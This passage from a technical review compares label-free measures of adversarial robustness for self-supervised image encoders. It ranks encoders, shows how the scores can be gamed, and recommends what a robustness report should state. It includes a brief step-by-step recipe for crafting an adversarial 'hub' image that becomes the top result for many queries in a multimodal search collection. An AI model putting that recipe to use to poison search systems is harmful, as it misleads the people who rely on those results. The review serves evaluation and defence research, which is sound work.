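For brightness and contrast, similarity did not track AUROC. Similarity was often lowest at the setting labelled mildest, where it fell to 0.39 for the encoder CheXWorld, but AUROC kept falling up to the strongest setting. At the highest contrast, CheXWorld's AUROC was 0.47, down from 0.58 on clean images.

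The way the brightness settings are labelled explains some of this. The four settings multiply every pixel value by 0.3, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.2. A factor of 0.3 makes an image very dark, which is hardly mild, so a large movement of the embedding is unsurprising. But the main finding, that the largest movement did not coincide with the largest loss of accuracy, still holds. One possible reason is that darkening keeps the differences between tissues in proportion, whereas strong brightening can turn different tissues the same white.

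Mansur and colleagues then trained the small networks on clean and altered images together, with a loss that directly rewarded similarity between the two versions of each image. This raised the similarity above 0.97 in nearly every case. AUROC improved for most encoders, but RadJEPA's stayed at 0.53 under the strongest brightening. High similarity is weak evidence of robustness when training has optimised for it.

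The study did not calculate a correlation between similarity and AUROC. The main comparison used only 1,000 test images, and the clean AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.65, which left little room for it to fall. The results show that displacement and diagnosis can diverge, but not how often they do.

### Labels do not solve the problem of the task

If label-free scores predict failures poorly, researchers could instead measure robustness with labels on a convenient task and assume that it carries over to others. Çağatan and colleagues tested this assumption with eight encoders, comparing how much accuracy each lost under attack on ImageNet with how much it lost on other tasks.

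Losses on ImageNet predicted the losses of linear probes on other image-recognition datasets very well. The rank correlation was 0.79 for attacks made separately for each image, 0.83 for universal attacks (which apply one perturbation to all images), and 0.93 for all attacks together.

After the whole encoder was fine-tuned, the correlation dropped to 0.12 for per-image attacks but stayed at 0.88 for universal attacks. Fine-tuning apparently changes which individual perturbations work but leaves more systematic weaknesses in place. This agrees with Nern and colleagues' finding that displacement before fine-tuning doesn't predict robustness afterwards.

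For other kinds of task, the relation was weak even with frozen encoders. In segmentation, where a system assigns a class to every pixel, all eight encoders lost between 73% and 78% of their score, so they differed little from one another. In person detection, the rank correlation between the encoders' losses and their ImageNet losses was −0.29 (own calculation from the published scores).

The classifier accounts for part of the variation in accuracy loss. Çağatan and colleagues divided the average change in the direction of the classifier's scores by the average change in the direction of the embeddings. A high ratio means the classifier amplifies changes in the embeddings. Under a single-step FGSM attack, this ratio explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss among linear probes, depending on the dataset. After fine-tuning, it explained only 5% to 52%. Distances within and between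 classes, which describe the embeddings alone, showed no meaningful relation to robustness on CIFAR-10.

All four label-free measures rely on attacks that move the embedding. According to *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), such attacks work best against tasks that depend on overall content, such as classification and retrieval. Captioning, segmentation and depth estimation are more affected by attacks that disrupt attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of an image. An encoder with good label-free scores may therefore still be vulnerable on these finer-grained tasks.

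The 2022 encoders would be of limited use for testing this. In preliminary experiments for *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, SimCLR and SimSiam embeddings were not good enough for segmentation or depth estimation even without an attack, so the benchmark used DINO and DINOv2.

Displacement is probably most informative for systems that reject inputs far from all clean embeddings. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes an earlier attack that alters images to look unlike any normal input, so the system refuses to process them, whatever its task.

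## Why one robustness number can mislead

Choosing an encoder would be easier if one of the four measures, or an average of them, could stand for its robustness. Petrov and Kwiatkowska concluded from their benchmark that no single measure can. The case for this view has three steps:

1. The measures answer different questions.
2. Real encoders rank differently on them.
3. Anyone who reports only one number has therefore chosen which attack matters, and readers may not notice the choice.

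### Four scores from two attacks

The four scores describe only two kinds of attack. Breakaway risk and nearest-neighbour accuracy come from untargeted attacks, and overlap risk and adversarial margin come from targeted ones.

Different attacks can give opposite scores. Suppose an attack can move a cat at $(0, 0)$ and a dog at $(6, 0)$ by 4 towards each other or by 100 sideways. As in the earlier example with these positions, the untargeted attack moves them sideways, so breakaway risk is 0%. But the targeted attacks move the cat to $(4, 0)$ and the dog to $(2, 0)$, so overlap risk is 100%.

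Breakaway risk can also be high when overlap risk is zero. For example, if the cat's embedding is at 0 on a line and the dog's is at 10, an attack might be able to move the cat's embedding up to 6 towards the dog's but unable to move the dog's at all. The attacked cat is then closer to the dog than to its own original, while the attacked dog stays where it was. Breakaway risk is therefore 50%, the same as for an encoder that has lost all trace of the original. Overlap risk is 0% because the pair does not overlap from either side.

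### How the seven encoders rank

The table ranks the seven standard ResNet-50 encoders on six of the published results, with 1 as best. It leaves out nearest-neighbour accuracy, on which nearly all of them tie at zero.

| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Distance moved, 5 steps | Overlap risk | Median margin | Impersonation, 50 steps | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR v2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
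| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 2 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| SimSiam | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| PixPro | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| MoCo with non-semantic negatives | 5 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| MoCo v2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AMDIM | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Five of the seven encoders come first in at least one column. AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk but the highest breakaway risk, so someone who looked at only one of these measures would think it either the best or the worst of the group.

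The rank correlation is −0.25 between breakaway risk and overlap risk, and 0.96 between overlap risk and adversarial margin (own calculations). The 0.96 correlation is weak evidence that two independent tests agree, because both scores use the same two distances from the same pairs of pictures. Breakaway risk and the distance moved after 5 steps both come from untargeted attacks, but their correlation is only 0.14 (own calculation).

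The true correlation behind the −0.25 could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6, and adding MAE and MoCo v3 changes the estimate only to −0.30 (own calculations). Seven encoders are too few to establish a general relationship, so the negative correlation doesn't show that the two risks are opposites. Yang and Zhou registered a similar prediction about their own scores in advance. They expected that encoders whose attacked pictures looked most similar to the target would give a separate model the least evidence of the target. The prediction failed when they added more encoders, because SigLIP came last on both scores.

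AMDIM's rank also depends on the distance measure. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska ran a 5-step targeted attack with a budget of 0.05 and measured Euclidean distance, AMDIM kept 80.8% of the distance to the target, the largest share of any model. It came last, with 62.0%, when they scored the same attacks by the largest difference in any single coordinate. Both results were close, with PixPro 0.3 points behind in the first case and MoCo with non-semantic negatives 0.2 points ahead in the second. After 50 steps, switching measures still moved AMDIM from first place to fifth.

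One encoder can be more robust than another on one label-free measure and less robust on a different one. In the 2022 paper's tables, the version of MoCo v2 adversarially fine-tuned on targeted attacks does worse than SimCLR v2, a standard encoder, on breakaway risk (0.049% compared with 0.039%) but better on nearest-neighbour accuracy (17.0% compared with 0.1%). More of the fine-tuned encoder's attacked images keep their original as nearest neighbour, but those that fail have an average of about 850 images closer than the original, compared with about 560 for SimCLR v2 (own calculation). The breakaway risk figures contradict the paper's statement that the worst adversarially fine-tuned version of MoCo v2 beats the best standard encoder on every label-free measure.

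MAE shows the same pattern as AMDIM, ranking seventh of the nine standard encoders on breakaway risk but first on overlap risk. The other sentence is therefore wrong that MAE has the lowest breakaway risk.

### Good scores from useless or altered encoders

An encoder that gives every image the same embedding has perfect scores on breakaway risk (0%), overlap risk (0%) and nearest-neighbour accuracy (100%), because ties do not count as failures. Its adversarial margin is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. A linear probe on this encoder does no better than guessing.

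Counting a tie as half a failure would expose the problem, because the constant encoder would then have a breakaway risk and an overlap risk of 50%. The universal quantile already gives this encoder the worst possible value, 100%, because every clean distance is zero and therefore no larger than the displacement, which is also zero.

Something similar happens in practice in metric learning, where researchers train encoders so that distances between embeddings reflect similarity. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) reports that ordinary adversarial training can make such a model collapse, because the attacked examples are too hard to learn from. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, note that earlier defences trained against weaker attacks to avoid this collapse, and propose controlling the difficulty of the attacked examples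 instead.

An encoder can also gain good scores without losing any information. Divide each picture into 64 regions and let $b_1(x), \dots, b_{64}(x)$ be their average brightnesses. Append these to the embedding with a large weight $\lambda$:

$$g(x) = \big(f(x),\ \lambda b_1(x),\ \dots,\ \lambda b_{64}(x)\big).$$

With $\lambda$ large enough, the brightness values determine nearly all distances. An attack can change each average by at most $\varepsilon$, so it moves this part of the embedding by at most $8\lambda\varepsilon$. Two pictures whose regional brightnesses differ by a root-mean-square amount $r$ lie $8\lambda r$ apart. By the half-distance condition, neither can break away towards the other if $r > 2\varepsilon$. They cannot overlap either, and their margin is at least

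$$1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{r}.$$

At a budget of 0.05, a pair with $r = 0.3$ has a margin of at least 67%, whereas the highest median margin among the benchmark's standard encoders is 11.1%. A pair can fail only if its two images differ by no more than 0.1 anywhere in the picture, and unrelated photographs are rarely that similar.

A linear probe can give the new coordinates a weight of zero. It then returns the same answers as before, and the same attacked images fool it. An attack on all of $g$ would be wasted on changing brightness, but an attacker who knows the encoder can ignore the brightness coordinates and attack $f$.

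The trick only works with many brightness values. With a single average for the whole picture, many photographs would be nearly equal in brightness. If the averages were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, then after a shift of 0.05, roughly 15% of the other pictures would be closer to the shifted picture than its original is (own calculation). Breakaway risk would therefore be far higher than for any encoder in the benchmark.

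Even rescaling a single coordinate can change the scores. Suppose one picture has the embedding $(0, 0)$ and another has $(4, 2)$, and an attack can raise the first coordinate by up to 3. The attacked embedding $(3, 0)$ is 3 from its original and about 2.2 from the other picture, so it breaks away. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 moves the other picture to $(4, 20)$, and the attacked embedding no longer breaks away. But a probe that separates the two pictures by whether the first coordinate is above 2 misclassifies the attacked embedding in both cases.

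Multiplying a coordinate by 10 is an invertible linear map, so it destroys no information. Every linear probe on the old embeddings has a counterpart on the new ones with identical scores. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the expected loss on a labelled task depends only on the finished predictor. The same predictor can therefore be split into an encoder and a final layer in different ways without changing the loss, even though the embeddings may have different nearest neighbours.

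A tester could remove this ambiguity by rescaling the embeddings so that clean images vary equally in every direction. Two encoders related by an invertible linear map would then have the same distances. But rescaling only makes sense if the application doesn't use the raw distances. In a search engine that ranks pictures by raw distance, multiplying a coordinate by 10 changes the results users get, so the robustness scores should change too.

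### One picture that matches every query

All four measures can miss an attack in which one crafted picture becomes the nearest neighbour of many different queries. In spaces with many dimensions, some points are naturally close to an unusually large number of others. Such points are called hubs. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, showed how to create one on purpose:

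1. Collect about 100 typical queries, scale their embeddings to length 1 and average them.
2. Take any picture, such as an advertisement, and use PGD to bring its embedding as close as possible in direction to this average. They allowed 1,000 steps and a budget of 16/255.
3. Upload the altered picture to the collection that people search.

One test of this attack used a collection of 5,000 photographs, with 25,000 captions as queries, and ImageBind, an encoder that places pictures, text and sound in one space. A single crafted picture was the top result for more than 21,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub was the top result for 102. The attack works because captions and photographs occupy different parts of the space. A photograph and its own caption have an average cosine similarity of only 0.311, while the crafted picture averaged 0.392 across all the captions.

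Searches that used a picture as the query were less vulnerable. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, crafted pictures ranked first for 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the encoder, and reached the top ten for 67% to 91%. A picture placed at random would reach the top ten for 5% of queries (own calculation).

The four measures can miss a large change in an embedding's length. Suppose an encoder's clean embeddings all have length 10 and are mutually perpendicular, so any two are about 14.1 apart. An attack can shorten an embedding to length 2 but cannot change its direction.

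- An attacked embedding is 8 from its original and about 10.2 from every other picture. Breakaway risk is 0% and nearest-neighbour accuracy is 100%.
- Targeted attacks also shorten the embeddings to length 2. The two distances in the overlap test are then 10.2 and 8, so overlap risk is 0% and the margin is 16%.

These scores are better than those of any standard encoder in the benchmark. But a shortened picture is at a distance of 10.2 from every other picture, while the others are 14.1 from one another. If somebody adds it to a photo library, it becomes the top result for every query whose true match is more than 10.2 away.

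The four measures compare an attacked picture with its own original. To detect hubs, a tester also has to count how many queries would return the attacked picture. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, use such a count to screen documents before they enter a text search system. For $M$ test queries $q_j$, let $\tau_j$ be the similarity of the $k$-th best existing result. The hub score of a new item $z$ is the share of queries whose top $k$ results it would enter:

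$$h(z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sim}(z, q_j) > \tau_j\big].$$

This needs no labels, so it could be a fifth measure. The tester would craft hubs from one set of images and compute their scores on another.

A hub score averaged over all queries can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues made hubs aimed at queries that contain a particular word. These hubs came first for 28.6% of queries with the word and 0.2% of unrelated queries. Hubs aimed at a group of queries with similar meaning came first for all of that group and 8.6% of the others. A standard correction for natural hubs reduced the success of general hubs from 85.1% to 0%, but hubs aimed at a group still came first for 95.3% of its queries.

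Researchers disagree about whether defenders need a separate score for each topic. In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) detected 90% of crafted hubs while flagging 0.2% of items. Scanning topic by topic caught all the targeted hubs that a general scan had missed. Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from scoring by topic with five text encoders. They explain that the topics' embeddings share a common direction, so a document that attracts queries on one topic also attracts queries on others. But their screen flagged 86% of natural hubs along with the crafted ones. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) adds that an attacker can spread the attack over several documents aimed at one query, each of which looks normal by itself.

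### When one number may be enough

Knowing the application can show which attack matters. Suppose a company wants to recognise altered copies of its archived pictures by looking up the nearest embedding. The relevant failure is returning the wrong picture, so nearest-neighbour accuracy on that archive is a sensible main score. A poor overlap risk on PASS is not a reason for the company to reject an encoder.

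This objection is sound, but only for the application in question. For a classifier built on the encoder, none of the four measures reliably predicted the impersonation rates, so the classifier's own failure rate is the better single number. People who publish an encoder for others to use cannot know the application in advance.

Another objection is that the disagreements matter only when encoders are about equally robust, and that a large gain in robustness improves every score. Adversarial fine-tuning of MoCo v2 did improve all four measures. Within both the MoCo v2 and MoCo v3 families, the measures also give the same order for the fine-tuned encoders, apart from ties. The version trained with attacks on the contrastive loss is best, followed by those trained with untargeted and then targeted attacks.

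But robustness scores can disagree even when the changes are large. Fine-tuning MoCo v3, for example, improved its overlap risk but worsened its breakaway risk. Even when all the scores agree, the most robust encoder can have the lowest clean accuracy. In both families, the order for clean accuracy is exactly the reverse of the order for robustness. The most robust version of MoCo v2 has a probe accuracy of 57.2%, while the least robust has 60.2%.

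### Stable embeddings and accurate embeddings

Work on newer encoders has made this trade-off easier to control. FARE, a label-free method for adversarial fine-tuning, trains an encoder $f$ so that even attacked images stay close to the embeddings that the original encoder $f_0$ gave to the clean images. It minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

Training with large budgets can pull the clean embeddings away from their original positions. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, therefore add a limit on how far they may move:

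$$\|f(x) - f_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|f_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

A small second network sets a penalty for each image, which grows when the clean embedding moves further than the limit. Training alternates between the encoder and this penalty network. With $\rho = 0.1$, a clean embedding may move by at most 32% of its original length (own calculation). A larger $\rho$ permits more robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

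The table shows the accuracy of a small version of DINOv2 on ImageNet, with a fixed classifier. The first column gives the budget used in fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, 4/255 | 69.2% | 51.2% | 30.7% | 2.9% |
| LORE, 4/255 | 77.3% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 5.8% |
| FARE, 8/255 | 55.1% | 42.7% | 30.0% | 8.1% |
| LORE, 8/255 | 75.1% | 48.8% | 36.8% | 13.7% |

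Three of these encoders have almost the same accuracy under an attack at 4/255, between 30.0% and 30.7%, but their clean accuracy ranges from 55.1% to 77.3%. Somebody who saw only the 4/255 results would have no reason to prefer LORE to FARE at the smaller training budget, although LORE classifies about 8 more clean images in every 100 correctly. The ranking also depends on the attack budget. FARE is slightly more accurate than LORE at 2/255 and 4/255 but less accurate at 8/255.

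LORE still trades clean accuracy for robustness. Khodabandeh and colleagues also tested CLIP on 13 datasets it had not been specifically trained on. Average clean accuracy fell from 64.0% to 50.2% with LORE and to 44.7% with FARE, both trained at 4/255. Under an attack of the same strength, accuracy was 0% for the original CLIP, 22.5% with LORE and 18.2% with FARE.

The constraint also measures how far fine-tuning moves clean embeddings from the original ones, which the four label-free scores do not. Those scores compare an encoder's embeddings only with one another, so they would not change if fine-tuning rotated the whole space. But such a rotation would ruin a system that compares the embeddings with captions, or with a database that the old encoder produced. Anyone who offers a fine-tuned encoder as a replacement should therefore report this distance too.

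Making an encoder more robust can also make it more accurate on some tasks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested encoders on judging which of two pictures is more similar to a third. Adversarial fine-tuning improved clean performance on this task by 3% to 7%, even though it lowered performance on others. So clean accuracy on one task can be as poor a summary of an encoder as robustness under one attack.

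### Averaging several scores

If no single measure is enough, one could combine several. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* proposes an Empirical Robustness Score for encoders used in image search. The score is the plain average of the results from nine attacks, including the untargeted embedding attack, with each result converted to a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is more robust.

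The table shows the score for two defences. Embedding-shifted training trains the encoder on images changed by the untargeted embedding attack. Anti-collapse training pulls a matching and a non-matching image together and teaches the encoder to separate them. Clean recall is the share of unattacked queries whose top result has the right class.

| Data | Defence | Clean recall | Robustness score |
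|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | none | 99.0% | 13.3 |
| | embedding-shifted | 98.3% | 40.5 |
| | anti-collapse | 98.6% | 78.6 |
| Birds | none | 53.9% | 3.8 |
| | embedding-shifted | 8.5% | 5.3 |
| | anti-collapse | 27.5% | 33.9 |

The score is a good guide for handwritten digits, where anti-collapse training makes the encoder far more robust with almost no loss of accuracy. For birds, embedding-shifted training raises the average score from 3.8 to 5.3 but leaves the encoder nearly useless, with clean recall falling from 53.9% to 8.5%.

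The largest gain among the components of the average was 9.3 points, from smaller displacement under the untargeted attack. Recall under an attack that pushes a query towards its closest wrong match fell from 14.1% to 4.0% (own calculations). The displacement component does not account for how far apart the clean embeddings are, so it can improve simply because the embeddings have bunched together.

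Any average also depends on which measures the tester includes. Averaging the seven encoders' ranks on breakaway risk, overlap risk and adversarial margin puts PixPro first. If the tester leaves out the margin because it nearly duplicates overlap risk, SimCLR v2 comes first (own calculation).

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) had a similar problem with a composite score for image classifiers. The paper compared two tests of adversarial robustness, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.64. Under the harsher test, AutoAttack, nearly all models scored close to zero, so the few adversarially trained ones stood many standard deviations above the rest. Robustness then dominated the composite, and only adversarially robust models reached the top five. The paper recommends weighting the composite to suit the user's needs.

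A more cautious approach is to discard only encoders that another encoder beats on every measure. SimCLR v2 beats three of the other six on all four label-free measures, so this rule would discard those three. But one of them is MoCo v2, which has the lowest impersonation rate of the seven after 50 steps. Composites and elimination rules can shorten a list of candidates, but they can't correct for measures that don't predict the failure in question.

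### What a robustness report should state

Petrov and Kwiatkowska recommend reporting the label-free measures alongside a linear probe's accuracy on ordinary images and on images without fine detail. The drop in accuracy between the two shows how much the encoder relies on fine patterns. It was 9.6 points for AMDIM but only 1.6 points for MoCo v2 fine-tuned on targeted attacks. Lei and colleagues likewise report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and attack success separately in their 2026 paper on defending encoders.

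Readers also need the settings behind each score. The table lists them with the values from the 2022 benchmark.

| What to state | Why it matters | 2022 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | A constant encoder can get perfect robustness scores | Linear probe on ImageNet |
| Distance, and any rescaling | Either can change which embeddings are neighbours | Euclidean, for both attack and comparison |
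| Reference set and its size | More images, or more similar ones, lower nearest-neighbour accuracy | PASS, about 1.44 million images |
| Budget | The order of two encoders can change with it | 0.05 per pixel value |
| Attack, step size and number of steps | A short search can miss the worst change | U-PGD, steps of 0.001; 25 for breakaway risk, 10 for overlap risk |
| Number of attacked images, and the spread of results | A few extreme images can dominate an average | 1,000 images or pairs; averages and medians only |

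Embeddings take up little space, so a tester can also publish them for the clean and attacked images. Others could then recompute all four measures with another distance or reference set, but they would need to run new attacks to test a new budget or a longer search.
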